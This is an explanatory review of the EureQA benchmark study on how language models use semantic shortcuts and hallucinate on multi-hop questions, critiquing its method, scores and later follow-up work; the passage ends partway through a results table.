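# EureQA: Muhao Chen and colleagues' study of semantic shortcuts and hallucination in reasoning chains

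## What the study asks

EureQA is a set of 2,991 questions that test how a language model reaches an answer that takes several steps to find. A model may work through the steps or guess from names that tend to occur together, and on many questions both methods give the same answer. In *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built EureQA to distinguish between the two methods. They replaced most of the helpful names in each question with descriptions, so that a model has to work out what the descriptions refer to before it can answer. They posted a first version of the paper in November 2023 and published it in June 2024 in the proceedings of NAACL, a leading conference on language processing. The models they tested, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023, and much stronger ones have long since replaced them.

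The six authors are Bangzheng Li, Ben Zhou, Fei Wang, Xingyu Fu, Dan Roth and Muhao Chen. Li and Chen work at the University of California, Davis, where Chen directs the Language Understanding and Knowledge Acquisition (LUKA) Lab and Li is his doctoral student. The paper lists Zhou, Fu and Roth at the University of Pennsylvania and Wang at the University of Southern California. Chen was an assistant professor when the paper appeared, and UC Davis now lists him as an associate professor of computer science. He spent 2019 and 2020 as a postdoctoral researcher in Roth's group at Pennsylvania, and in the Cognitive Computation Group's *Interview with Muhao Chen (CCG 2019-2020)* he describes continuing to work with Roth and others from the group on reasoning in language models. Chen had seen a related problem in earlier work. In *Research Statement*, Chen (2025) recounts finding that models built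 to extract information from a text would often "guess" an answer unrelated to it.

### Associations and shortcuts

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. It picks up facts this way, along with associations between words and names that often appear near each other, whatever the reason. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, because the fact that an actor starred in a film shows up in text largely as the actor's name and the film's title appearing together.

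Researchers call a question multi-hop if answering it requires combining several facts, with one hop for each fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*: which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? The two facts needed are her birth year, 1984, and the host of the 1984 games, the United States. But a model could answer correctly without using the year. Johansson's name has presumably appeared beside "United States" many times in the training text, and "United States" is also a likely guess after the words "the country of". Yang and colleagues treat both as shortcuts. By their criterion, a model's success on the whole question does not show that it combined the facts if it can also give the right answer after seeing only part of the question. They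 found that 85% of the test questions in one earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

Shortcuts are common in machine learning. The standard example is a program that learns to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, so the program can score well by looking at the background, but it then misclassifies a landbird photographed at the shore. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation as one between the right answer and a feature that whoever set the task doesn't consider relevant. It uses "shortcut" only for a model's reliance on such a correlation. A spurious correlation can still be real. Waterbirds do live near water, and relying on the water is a shortcut only because the task was to judge the bird.

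Models learn shortcuts because training rewards the right output regardless of how they reach it. The bird-sorting program receives labeled pictures but no explanation of what makes a waterbird, so if the background is easier to learn than the shape of the bill, the program tends to rely on the background. The survey also recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them. Removing that cue while keeping the questions the same exposed the shortcut, because Hans could no longer answer when he could not see a face.

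Li and colleagues apply that procedure to names. They study semantic shortcuts, in which the model reaches an answer because it associates that answer with words in the question, without working through the question's conditions. When a word or name misleads the model into a plausible wrong answer this way, they call it a deceptive cue. The result is a hallucination, the field's term for a fluent, plausible but false statement.

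### DiCaprio and Sandler

The paper opens with the question of who produced the film *Gardener of Eden* and starred in *J. Edgar*. Someone reasoning through it would list the producers of *Gardener of Eden* (Allen Bain, Leonardo DiCaprio and Brad Simpson), list the cast of *J. Edgar*, and look for a name on both lists. GPT-3.5 correctly answered DiCaprio.

Li and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 only the two titles and the word "actor", with no question, and let it write freely. It almost always wrote "Leonardo DiCaprio". Since three keywords are enough to produce the answer, a correct reply to the full question is no evidence of whether GPT-3.5 checked who produced one film and who acted in the other. A model that had compared the two lists would have given the same name. The keyword test shows that a shortcut was available, but finding out whether GPT-3.5 took it requires removing the shortcut.

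Li and colleagues replaced the title *J. Edgar* with a label such as "Film B" and described the film. They then did the same to a name in that description, and so on. Each replaced name and its two clues make one layer. When the question had three layers, GPT-3.5 answered Adam Sandler.

The paper's appendix carries the same question to five layers:

| Hidden name | Separate fact | Link to the next name | Solution |
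|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | produced *Gardener of Eden* | starred in Film B | Leonardo DiCaprio |
| Film B | Brian Grazer was a producer | Company C made it | *J. Edgar* |
| Company C | produced *Invictus* | Person D founded it | Malpaso Productions |
| Person D | starred in *Every Which Way but Loose* | produced Film E | Clint Eastwood |
| Film E | Malpaso Productions produced it | stars Brian Dennehy | *The Stars Fell on Henrietta* |

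The solver starts at the bottom of the chain, with a name that the question supplies. *The Stars Fell on Henrietta* is the only Brian Dennehy film that Malpaso Productions made. Its producers include Clint Eastwood and David Valdes, and of the two only Eastwood starred in *Every Which Way but Loose*. Eastwood and *Invictus* then lead to Malpaso, his company, which made that film. Malpaso and Brian Grazer lead to *J. Edgar*, which returns the solver to the original question. (The solution printed in the paper credits *J. Edgar* with two of the producers of *Gardener of Eden*, but this mistake doesn't change the answer.) At each step, the solver recalls a list and keeps the item that meets the other clue. This is simple but takes a good deal of memory, since the first step alone requires recalling most of Dennehy's filmography.

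Li and colleagues suggest that the wrong answer, Sandler, "may be" due to an association with the name "Adam". The word "Eden" brings Adam to mind, the writer and main character of *Gardener of Eden* are both called Adam, and GPT-3.5 almost always named Sandler when asked for actors called Adam. On this account, the title *Gardener of Eden* helped the model towards DiCaprio when it appeared with *J. Edgar*, but became a deceptive cue when it appeared alone. Each link is plausible, but it is easy to find such an explanation after the fact for almost any wrong name. One test would be to replace *Gardener of Eden* with another film that DiCaprio produced, keep the rest of the chain the same, and see whether the model still answers Sandler.

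GPT-3.5 could also have ruled Sandler out without solving any of the chain, because the longer question still includes the title *Gardener of Eden*, and he did not produce that film. One would expect this mistake from a model that goes by association and ignores the conditions, but equally from a model that could not recall who produced a minor film from 2007, so this example alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

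It is also unclear what kind of hallucination this is. Li and colleagues list three kinds from earlier research, in which the false statement conflicts with the user's input, the context, or established facts. Papers differ on what counts as a conflict with context. *OnionEval* (2025), a benchmark for smaller language models, limits the term to a model that contradicts its own earlier output, while *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) applies it to a model that contradicts information the user has supplied. The answer "Adam Sandler" conflicts with both the facts about the two films and the conditions in the question. Li and colleagues do not assign their error to any of the three kinds. They say earlier work had not examined hallucination on questions that require reasoning or checked whether models keep to the correct path. They define their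 own category, hallucination "induced by semantic associations", by the cause of the error, which is harder to establish than a conflict because a reader can look up whether Sandler produced the film but not why GPT-3.5 named him.

### The argument from failure

In its strongest form, the paper's argument about the cause of wrong answers assumes that a model has learned every fact a question draws on. It also assumes that the path to the answer is simple, is the same in every question, and has exactly one right result at each step. A model that follows this path will reach the answer, so a model that produces a plausible wrong name must have left the path and taken the name from another source. The obvious candidate is the names in the question and their associations. Li and colleagues write that failure on such a task "directly suggests that the LLM is taking incorrect shortcuts during inference".

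Chen and colleagues conclude that models of the time answered questions mainly by semantic association, so high scores on other tests might overstate how well those models reasoned. Such shortcuts work well enough on common questions, where the familiar name is usually right, but fail on questions unlike the model's training text. GPT-4, the best model they tested, reached about 62% on the longest hard questions, even with worked examples.

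The strength of this inference depends on whether the model really knows the facts. Li and colleagues drew them from DBpedia, a public database built from Wikipedia, and kept only statements that GPT-3.5 confirmed when asked. Their project page, *Are LLMs following the correct reasoning paths?*, states the intention: "EUREQA is not a knowledge game". But the chain requires the model to name the producers of *Gardener of Eden* unaided, which is harder than agreeing that DiCaprio produced it.

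The argument also needs a path that the model can follow. Li and colleagues can point to people, who solve nearly all of the questions, which is good evidence that the questions are sound and have unique answers. It is weaker evidence that a language model can follow the path, because keeping five unknowns in order may be difficult for a model even if it isn't for a person with a pencil.

The most demanding premise is that only a shortcut causes the failure. A model might instead confuse Person A with Person D, or get Film E wrong and then reason correctly from the wrong film to a wrong actor. The final name would then be false even though no association had led the model to it. Later work by Yang and colleagues gives this worry some support. They wrote multi-hop questions in which, as far as they could establish from 4.8 billion documents, the name in the question and the answer never appear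 together, and they counted only cases where the model could recall each fact separately. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. So a model can recall both facts, have no shortcut of this kind to the right answer, and still fail, for reasons that depend on the type of fact. The result does not carry over directly to EureQA, because Yang and colleagues made the models answer without writing out any steps. The models in the EureQA tests generally did write out steps, and the models Yang and colleagues tested did much better when they could do the same.

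*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) also bears on this premise. It gave models questions along with plausible but false chains of reasoning that led to wrong answers. The false chains cut one standard accuracy measure by up to 45% in relative terms, yet the models tended to ignore words that were merely misleading. If that holds for EureQA as well, a stray "Eden" is less likely to be the cause of an error than the Sandler story suggests. However, Li and colleagues did not rely only on the argument from failure. They also measured whether GPT-4 did better on questions whose visible names are closer in meaning to the correct answer, as it should if associations were guiding it, and found a strong correlation.

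## Building the questions and scoring the models

The argument from failure requires questions with one answer, a clear path to it, and facts that the model knows. Li and colleagues tried to meet all three requirements, and built the questions almost entirely with code.

### From a well-known name to a chain

DBpedia stores facts as triplets, such as (Jason Connery, father, Sean Connery). Li and colleagues used its September 2021 snapshot, which is old enough that the models' training data should include the same facts from Wikipedia.

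Chen and colleagues started from the answer. They collected well-known names, which they call seed entities, from GPT-3.5 and from the website of the polling company YouGov. From each seed, a program took up to 50 random walks through the database. At each step it picked a relation leading from the current entity to another one, and separately picked a fact about the current entity. Each walk ended after five steps, or earlier if no valid step remained. The program then discarded duplicate chains.

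In the paper's notation, layer i consists of a hidden entity eᵢ, a fact fᵢ about it, and a relation rᵢ linking it to the next entity, eᵢ₊₁. In the question about *Gardener of Eden*, e₁ is Leonardo DiCaprio, f₁ is that he produced that film, r₁ is "starred in", and e₂ is *J. Edgar*. The solver starts from Brian Dennehy, the last entity in the walk.

Only the seed has to be well known. Four steps from DiCaprio, the walk reached *The Stars Fell on Henrietta*, a 1995 film that grossed less than $100,000, although Li and colleagues say they use only "common facts" that models should have memorized.

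The relation at each step must lead to more than one entity, to avoid a direct association between neighboring entities. Tiger Woods has won several awards, so "award" is a valid relation for him, but "college" is not, because DBpedia lists only Stanford. However, the rule applies in the direction of the walk, and the solver works in the opposite direction. In another question from the paper, the answer is James Cameron and the next entity is *Terminator 2*. Cameron has directed many films, so "directed" passes the rule, but *Terminator 2* has only one director, so a solver who has found the film needs no other clue. Li and colleagues claim only that "in most cases" neither clue is enough by itself.

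The rule for choosing facts separates the easy set from the hard set. Let Rᵢ be all the entities in DBpedia that have relation rᵢ to eᵢ₊₁, and let Fᵢ be all those that fit fact fᵢ. Then:

- in every layer, eᵢ is the only entity in both Rᵢ and Fᵢ;
- in the easy set, eᵢ is the only entity in Fᵢ;
- in the hard set, Fᵢ contains at least one other entity.

The fact that Jason Connery's father is Sean Connery counts as easy, because Jason is Sean's only child. A hard fact about NBCUniversal is that its parent company is Comcast, which is also the parent company of Xfinity. In an easy question, the first fact already identifies the answer, so a solver who knows it can ignore the other four layers.

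### From the chain to the question

GPT-3.5 turned each triplet into a sentence after seeing two examples. The program then replaced the hidden names with a category and a letter, as in "Actor C stars in TV Series D". It took the category from DBpedia where possible and otherwise from GPT-3.5. It added an opening question, such as "Who is Person A?", and a last sentence that gives the name at the end of the chain.

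The program did not replace the names inside the separate facts, so a five-layer question still shows six real names, one in each fact and one at the end. These names can act as deceptive cues, but they can also give away part of the solution. The Dennehy question hides Malpaso Productions as Company C, but a later sentence names Malpaso as the producer of Film E. The Cameron question has a worse leak. Person D is described as Person C's spouse, and the next sentence identifies Linda Hamilton as Person D's spouse. A reader can work out that Person C is Linda Hamilton without knowing any films, which makes the two layers below her unnecessary. The paper's appendix prints only these two five-layer questions in full, so it is hard to tell how common such leaks are, but Li and colleagues describe no rule against them.

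### The two filters

Li and colleagues passed the chains through two filters. The first, which they call viability filtering, queried DBpedia for every entity that fits both clues in a layer and kept a chain only if every layer had exactly one match.

This check depends on the database being complete. On their project page, *Are LLMs following the correct reasoning paths?*, Li and colleagues guarantee a unique answer at each layer, but the second layer of the Dennehy question appears to have more than one. It asks for a film that Brian Grazer produced and Malpaso made. *J. Edgar* fits, but so does *Changeling*, which Eastwood directed three years earlier. Presumably the 2021 snapshot lacked one of the credits for *Changeling*. The final answer doesn't change, because none of the producers of *Gardener of Eden* starred in *Changeling*, but a solver who picks *Changeling* first has to notice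 the dead end and go back.

The solution printed in the paper wrongly describes *J. Edgar* as the only film that fits, in addition to the mistake about who produced it. These errors matter a little more than they would in an ordinary illustration, because Li and colleagues used the solution as one of the two worked examples in the few-shot prompt for five-layer questions. They probably had little effect on the models' scores, since the example still takes the steps in the right order.

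The second filter tested whether GPT-3.5 had the relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues restored the real names in each sentence and asked GPT-3.5 three times whether the statement was correct, "Yes or No?", taking the majority answer. A layer passed only if GPT-3.5 confirmed both of its sentences. They did not run this test on GPT-4, Gemini-Pro or Llama-2, so applying the filter to those models assumes that they have all the knowledge GPT-3.5 has. They also describe no check with false statements, which would have shown how often GPT-3.5 answers yes to a statement that is plausible but wrong.

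After filtering, 428 easy and 1,363 hard questions remained, all with five layers. Li and colleagues then removed one layer at a time from 300 of the hard questions, which gave them another 300 questions at each depth from four layers down to one. The total is 2,991 questions, including 1,200 that are shortened versions of others.

### How a response counts as correct

Li and colleagues gave each model the questions in two ways. The direct prompt contains only the question. The few-shot prompt first gives two worked examples of the same depth, with human-written solutions that start from the visible name at the end of the chain. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro, a Google model, answered each question five times, and the majority answer counted. GPT-4 answered each question once because of the cost.

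A response counts as correct if the answer's name appears anywhere in it. This is a practical rule for long, free-form responses, but it checks neither the steps nor the conclusion. If the correct answer is DiCaprio, a model that lists him among the three producers of *Gardener of Eden* and then settles on Brad Simpson would still get full credit. Longer responses have more chances to include the right name, and the worked examples encourage models to write out their steps, so some of the benefit of the few-shot prompt may come from the scoring rule. The rule can also mark a right answer wrong when a model gives the film or company under a slightly different name.

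### The scores

The table gives accuracy on the hard set, in percent. The paper refers to GPT-3.5 as ChatGPT.

| Model and prompt | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 22.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 53.3 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| Gemini-Pro, direct | 45.0 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini-Pro, few-shot | 49.3 | 23.5 | 28.6 | 24.3 | 21.5 |
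| GPT-4, direct | 60.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 76.0 | 63.7 | 61.7 | 63.7 | 61.9 |

Li and colleagues describe a "notable decline" for all models as the questions get longer. They report an average fall between depth one and depth five of 14.2 points with the few-shot prompt and 14.3 with the direct prompt. Those figures match the averages for the two OpenAI models only. Gemini-Pro fell by 27.8 points with either prompt, and including it raises the averages to about 18.7 and 18.8. The first version of the paper did not cover Gemini-Pro, so perhaps the authors added its scores later without updating the averages.

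The decline is also less gradual than the averages suggest. With worked examples, GPT-4 lost 12.3 points when the second layer was added and almost nothing after that. On 300 questions, chance can move a score of this size by about five points either way, so its results at depths two to five are effectively the same. This is odd because each step relies on the one before. If GPT-4 had a 76% chance of getting each layer right, independently of the others, it would solve only about 25% of five-layer questions, but it solved 61.9%. Either the added layers are much easier than the first, or GPT-4 can often reach the answer without solving them.

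GPT-3.5 gained far more than GPT-4 from the worked examples. Its score on one-layer questions rose from 22.3% to 53.3%, although the examples contain no facts about those questions. Its low direct scores must therefore be partly due to its method of answering, not only to missing knowledge. Gemini-Pro gained little, and it did worse with the examples at depths two and four.

Li and colleagues also tested three sizes of Llama-2, Meta's openly available model. With the direct prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 45.0% at depth one to 12.1% at depth five, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 29.5% to 10.9%. Even the smallest model scored higher than GPT-3.5 at depth one with this prompt. The few-shot prompt raised the largest model's score at depth five to 34.5%, not far below GPT-3.5's, but lowered the two smaller models' scores at depths one to three.

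### The first version

The small Llama-2 models had the same trouble with worked examples in the first version of the paper, *Deceiving Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked at 20 questions that these models had answered correctly only without the examples. In about a fifth of them, the models had mixed up details from the examples with details from the question.

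That version had 1,600 five-layer questions and a different rule for choosing facts. The relation in a fact had to lead to a single entity, so "college" was valid for Tiger Woods because DBpedia lists only Stanford. Li and colleagues wanted this uniqueness to narrow down the candidates, but many people went to Stanford, so the fact doesn't single out Woods. The later rule for easy facts is instead based on whether anyone else fits the fact.

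GPT-4 with worked examples scored 77.8% on the first version's five-layer questions and 61.9% on the final hard set. GPT-3.5 with the direct prompt scored 47.5% on the first version and 7.2% on the final one. Li and colleagues used the same releases of both models each time. The new facts are the most obvious cause of the difference, and the scores on the final easy set also suggest this. But they may not explain all of it, because the questions were also new and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, rose from 0.7 to 0.8.

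Changing the question set lowered the score of GPT-4 with worked examples by almost 16 points, while going from two layers to five on the final hard set lowered it by less than two. In the first version, its score rose from 75.5% at depth two to 81.4% at depth four. The 62% in the paper's abstract reflects which facts Li and colleagues chose at least as much as the length of the chain.

### Later use

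Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) later used EureQA as training material in *Vector Policy Optimization*, to test a way of training models to produce varied answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to name all five hidden entities instead of only the last one, and scored each response by the share of names it got right. Checking every name shows which steps failed, which the original scoring did not.

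GRPO, the usual training method in their comparison, has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. Their own method, VPO, has the model write three answers in one response. It scores the set many times, each time giving the five names new random weights and counting only the best answer. Three answers that get different names right therefore score better than three copies of one answer.

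For the test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues collected 30 answers to each question and calculated the best score one could expect among a random 3 of them, and among all 30:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Best of 3 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.081 | 0.153 |
| GRPO | 0.212 | 0.236 |
| VPO | 0.213 | 0.279 |

Even the highest of these scores, 0.279, means that the best of 30 answers contained on average about 1.4 of the five names.

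Qwen3's 0.279 and GPT-4's 61.9% measure different things. GPT-4's figure is the share of questions for which a single response contained the final name. The Qwen3 figure averages over all five names, takes the best of many answers, and requires the exact Wikipedia title, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation. Qwen3 had also trained on 1,109 EureQA questions, and 156 of the 682 test questions shared their chain of entities with a training question, mostly because the easy and hard sets contain the same chains with different facts. Training and overlap would raise its score. Other choices could lower it, since Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues switched off the mode in which Qwen3 reasons at length before answering, and with GRPO they limited each response to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. They do not report how often the final name alone was right, so neither figure can be converted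 into the other.

One of their side results bears more directly on whether a model follows the chain. They found almost no correlation between getting one hidden name right and getting another right (0.03 on average). A model that worked back from the visible name would tend to get neighboring names right together, since each depends on the next. Qwen3 seems mostly to have gotten names right one at a time, perhaps from the separate facts or from leaks like the one that gives away Linda Hamilton. But correct names were rare, so the correlation is limited evidence, and a small model with little room to reason may not be typical.

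A brief search turned up no published EureQA scores for the leading models of 2026.

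## Telling a shortcut from other causes of error

A wrong answer to a EureQA question can come from an association between names, a missing fact or a mistake in the reasoning. An accuracy score doesn't show which, so Li and colleagues ran several further checks, mostly on GPT-4.

### Entity similarity

Their main check uses entity similarity, a measure of how closely the names in a question relate to its answer. They ran each name through a text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that related texts get similar vectors. For a question with answer a and other visible names n₁ to nₖ, the similarity is

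S = [v(a)·v(n₁) + v(a)·v(n₂) + … + v(a)·v(nₖ)] / k

where v gives the vector for a name and the dot stands for the dot product, which is larger when two vectors point the same way.

Li and colleagues then computed GPT-4's accuracy on all questions with a similarity between 0 and 0.1, moved this window up by 0.01, and repeated. Neighboring points on the resulting curve share most of their questions, so the curve looks smooth even where there is little data. Li and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient.

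Chen and colleagues reason that a model that takes the right path would be equally accurate at every level of similarity. Instead, accuracy rose with similarity for both GPT-4 and Llama-2.

But the curve would be flat only for a model that follows the chain without error. A model that follows the chain but sometimes fails to recall a fact could produce the same rise. Names that often appear together probably have similar vectors, and a model is also more likely to remember facts that link them. Questions with high similarity may also have more specific clues. For instance, Linda Hamilton's name in the James Cameron question could lead GPT-4 to her former husband by association, but it also helps a solver who reasons through the chain.

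A better test would compare the wrong answers with the correct ones. If associations with the visible names produce the wrong answers, those answers should on average be closer to the names than the correct answers are. Li and colleagues had the wrong answers and the embedding model, but they do not report this comparison.

A second pattern in the same data is harder to explain by poor recall. At equal similarity, GPT-4 was about as accurate on long questions as on short ones, especially below a similarity of 0.25. A model that worked through every layer and sometimes made a mistake should do worse with five layers than with one. Li and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gap between short and long questions comes mostly from their different mix of similarity scores. This is fair evidence that GPT-4 often didn't need every layer, but it doesn't show what GPT-4 did instead.

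### Easy facts

On the easy set, where each separate fact points to one entity, GPT-4 scored 66.4% with the direct prompt and 81.8% with the few-shot prompt. These scores average 19.7 points above its scores on five-layer hard questions. The gap was 15.4 points for Gemini-Pro and 7.0 for GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues attribute the gaps to semantic shortcuts and infer that GPT-4 is the best of the three at finding and using them.

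However, drawing the answer from such a fact is sound inference rather than guessing, even though it skips the other layers. GPT-4 gained the most from such facts, as one would expect of the model with the broadest knowledge. It is more surprising that, even with worked examples, GPT-4 missed 18% of the questions that a single sentence is enough to answer.

The easy set also complicates the similarity result. Below a similarity of about 0.25, GPT-4 did better on easy questions than on hard ones, but above that it did worse on the easy ones. Li and colleagues suggest that on easy questions GPT-4 reaches an answer after one or two names, without using the names most closely related to the answer. That is possible but difficult to test, because it uses associations to explain both why similar names help on hard questions and why they help less on easy ones. Chance may also have played a part,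 since the easy set has only 428 questions across the whole similarity scale.

### Depth

GPT-4's scores with worked examples stay flat as depth increases, which needs an explanation. The third column of this table extends the earlier calculation to every depth, assuming an independent 76% chance of success at each layer. The last column instead assumes that GPT-4 succeeds at any depth on 62% of questions and has a 37% chance of success at each layer on the rest, with both values chosen to fit the scores.

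| Depth | GPT-4, few-shot | 76% at each layer | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 57.8 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 63.9 |
| 4 | 63.7 | 33.4 | 62.7 |
| 5 | 61.9 | 25.4 | 62.3 |

The mixture fits within the margin of error, but at least three kinds of behavior could produce the 62%. GPT-4 could be guessing from associations. It could be starting near the top of the chain, from a fact that leaves few candidates. In the Cameron question, Person A is an author of *The Art of Avatar*, and DBpedia lists only three: Cameron, Jon Landau and Peter Jackson. Person A also directed a film, which leaves Cameron and Jackson, so a random guess between them would be right half the time. Or GPT-4 could be following the whole chain correctly on questions about people and films it knows well, which is the opposite of a shortcut, and the scores cannot rule that out.

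With the direct prompt, GPT-3.5 did better at depth five (7.2%) than at depth four (3.7%), which Li and colleagues also take as a sign that models do not always follow the path. But 3.7% of 300 questions is only 11 correct answers, too few to support much.

A more direct test would remove part of the chain and check whether the model still gives the right answer. *REALHOP* (2026), a framework for building and checking multi-hop questions, does this by deleting the evidence for one step. In EureQA, one could delete the sentence that links Person A to Film B, which would cut the answer off from all the lower layers. If GPT-4's accuracy stayed near 62%, the model could not have been relying on the chain.

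### Missing knowledge

Recognizing a true statement, which is all the knowledge filter tested, can be much easier than producing the missing name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though any right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked who her son was.

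They also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each in one order only, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who composed the work, but was right only about 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues later reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024).

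This matters for EureQA because the program builds each chain outward from the answer, and the solver has to work back to it. To get from Sean Connery to his son Jason, a model has to go from parent to child, the direction in which GPT-4 did badly. Sean Connery is far better known than most celebrities' parents, so this case is probably easier than most. A model could therefore pass the filter, follow the right path, and still fail because it cannot recall the next name.

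To test whether missing knowledge explained the errors, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the relevant facts for 300 randomly chosen five-layer hard questions. For "*Storm Warning* stars Actor D", for example, the prompt listed Ginger Rogers, Steve Cochran, Ronald Reagan and Doris Day. Each list had up to 20 names and always included the right one. The prompt also included one worked example. GPT-4 scored 62.0% with the lists and 61.9% without them.

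The lists reveal even more than the description suggests. In the example printed in the paper, they cover the hidden entities as well as the visible ones, and one entry names James Cameron, the final answer, as the director of *Terminator 2*. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact given in its prompt, so the reversal curse should not have been an obstacle here either. Missing knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's errors.

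The near-identical scores are partly luck, given the size of the sample. The lists could also have supplied some missing facts while their many plausible names caused new mistakes, so that the two effects offset each other. Li and colleagues do not report how many individual answers changed.

They conclude from this test that the bottleneck is GPT-4's ability to reason and break the question down, which is a different cause of error from a semantic shortcut. A model that loses track of which clue belongs to Person C would fail even when given the lists, whether or not any name had misled it.

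### Human solvers and other prompts

Two computer science PhD students independently answered the same 50 five-layer hard questions and averaged 95%. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But they could search DBpedia, including through a query tool that can return every entity meeting a given condition, so the test measured whether people can organize a search. Comparing their 95% with GPT-4's score from memory would therefore be misleading. GPT-4's 62.0% with supplied facts is the fairer comparison. That is still 33 points lower, though the students could choose what to look up next and GPT-4 had to work from a fixed list.

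Li and colleagues also tried Tree of Thought, a method in which a model proposes possible next steps and a program searches among them. They had GPT-3.5 use it to split each question into layers and solve them in order. Even with human-written examples of how to split a question, GPT-3.5 never produced a valid final answer. It had scored about 39% with two ordinary worked examples, so its complete failure here suggests that it could not handle the procedure at all, and provides little evidence about associations.

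Chen and colleagues doubt that any prompt would do much better than step-by-step examples unless it imposed the correct reasoning chain, which would defeat the purpose of the test. Their prediction was about the models of the time, and the failure of one method on the weaker OpenAI model is little evidence for it.

### Reading the wrong answers

Li and colleagues also read 20 randomly chosen wrong answers that GPT-4 gave to the few-shot prompt. In 16 of them, GPT-4 gave a plausible but false name at an intermediate step, and the error carried through to the end. In one case, it identified the founder of a rocket company as Elon Musk, of SpaceX, when the right answer was Jeff Bezos, of Blue Origin. They write that this "proves our claim" that the model relies on semantic cues.

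The Musk example looks like a shortcut, because most people would think of him first. But GPT-4 could also produce a false name at an intermediate step by misremembering a fact or mixing up two clues. To show that association was the cause, one would need to know whether the false names were more strongly associated with the question than the right ones. The sample is also small, so with 16 out of 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

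It is unclear whether these errors come from the final questions. The first version of the paper has the same passage, including the 80% figure and the Musk example, but Li and colleagues were then using a different set of questions. They probably carried the analysis over. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) does this kind of analysis more systematically, sorting the reasoning errors of six models on three multi-hop datasets into detailed categories.

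Written steps can also mislead the reader about how a model reached its answer. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained very small language models on two-step arithmetic. For example, the problem 2 × 9 − 19 was followed by the middle step 18 − 19 and then the result. They put random errors into some of the middle steps in the training data. After training, they replaced the number in the middle step and checked whether the final answer changed. When the training data had few errors, the models used the middle step. Above a certain error rate, the models did not use it and computed the answer directly from the original problem.

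Those models skipped a step without relying on any association between words, so a skipped step alone is not evidence of a semantic shortcut. The same procedure would work on EureQA. A researcher could replace "Malpaso Productions" in a model's written solution with another company, let the model continue, and see whether it still answers DiCaprio.

### Later experiments

Other groups have since varied the misleading material directly, which gives stronger evidence about causes than a correlation does. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* used two-step questions that came with ten paragraphs to read. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. The researchers replaced some of the irrelevant paragraphs with invented ones that described the team's playoff games at another arena and gave that arena's capacity.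 The false path differs from the true one only in having "playoff" instead of "home".

With four invented paragraphs, GPT-3.5's score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 78.5 to 43.1, and GPT-4's fell by 14 points. The finding that misleading words alone did little harm is based on three open models. Those models' scores also fell more when the invented paragraphs formed a complete false chain than when they were unconnected, although GPT-3.5's did not. The 2023 models therefore tended to accept a plausible path without checking every condition. This supports the broader claim that they did not keep to the question's conditions, though not the specific explanation involving "Eden".

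Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, separated the effect of false chains from that of remembered facts, and used newer models. They took multi-hop questions with supporting paragraphs and rewrote the paragraphs so that every intermediate and final answer was fictional. A model that answered from memory would now be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 59.1% to 50.9%, and adding false chains lowered it to 47.7%. (Their main results give 44.3% for what appears to be the same setting, which would double the second drop.) Conflict with memory thus reduced accuracy at least as much as the false chains did. But Yun and colleagues do not report how often the wrong answers were the real-world ones, which would show whether memory was the cause. Flaws in the machine-written paragraphs could also account for part of the drop.

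De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, removed the need for factual knowledge. They gave models addition problems in which words stood for digits and signs, along with the key. In one problem, 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". They used the same five additions with different kinds of words, and ran each ten times. The table gives the percentage of correct sums.

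| Model | Random letters | A statement | A request for a longer answer | A question with a one-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 82 | 60 | 40 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| DeepSeek r1 | 96 | 82 | 60 | 40 |
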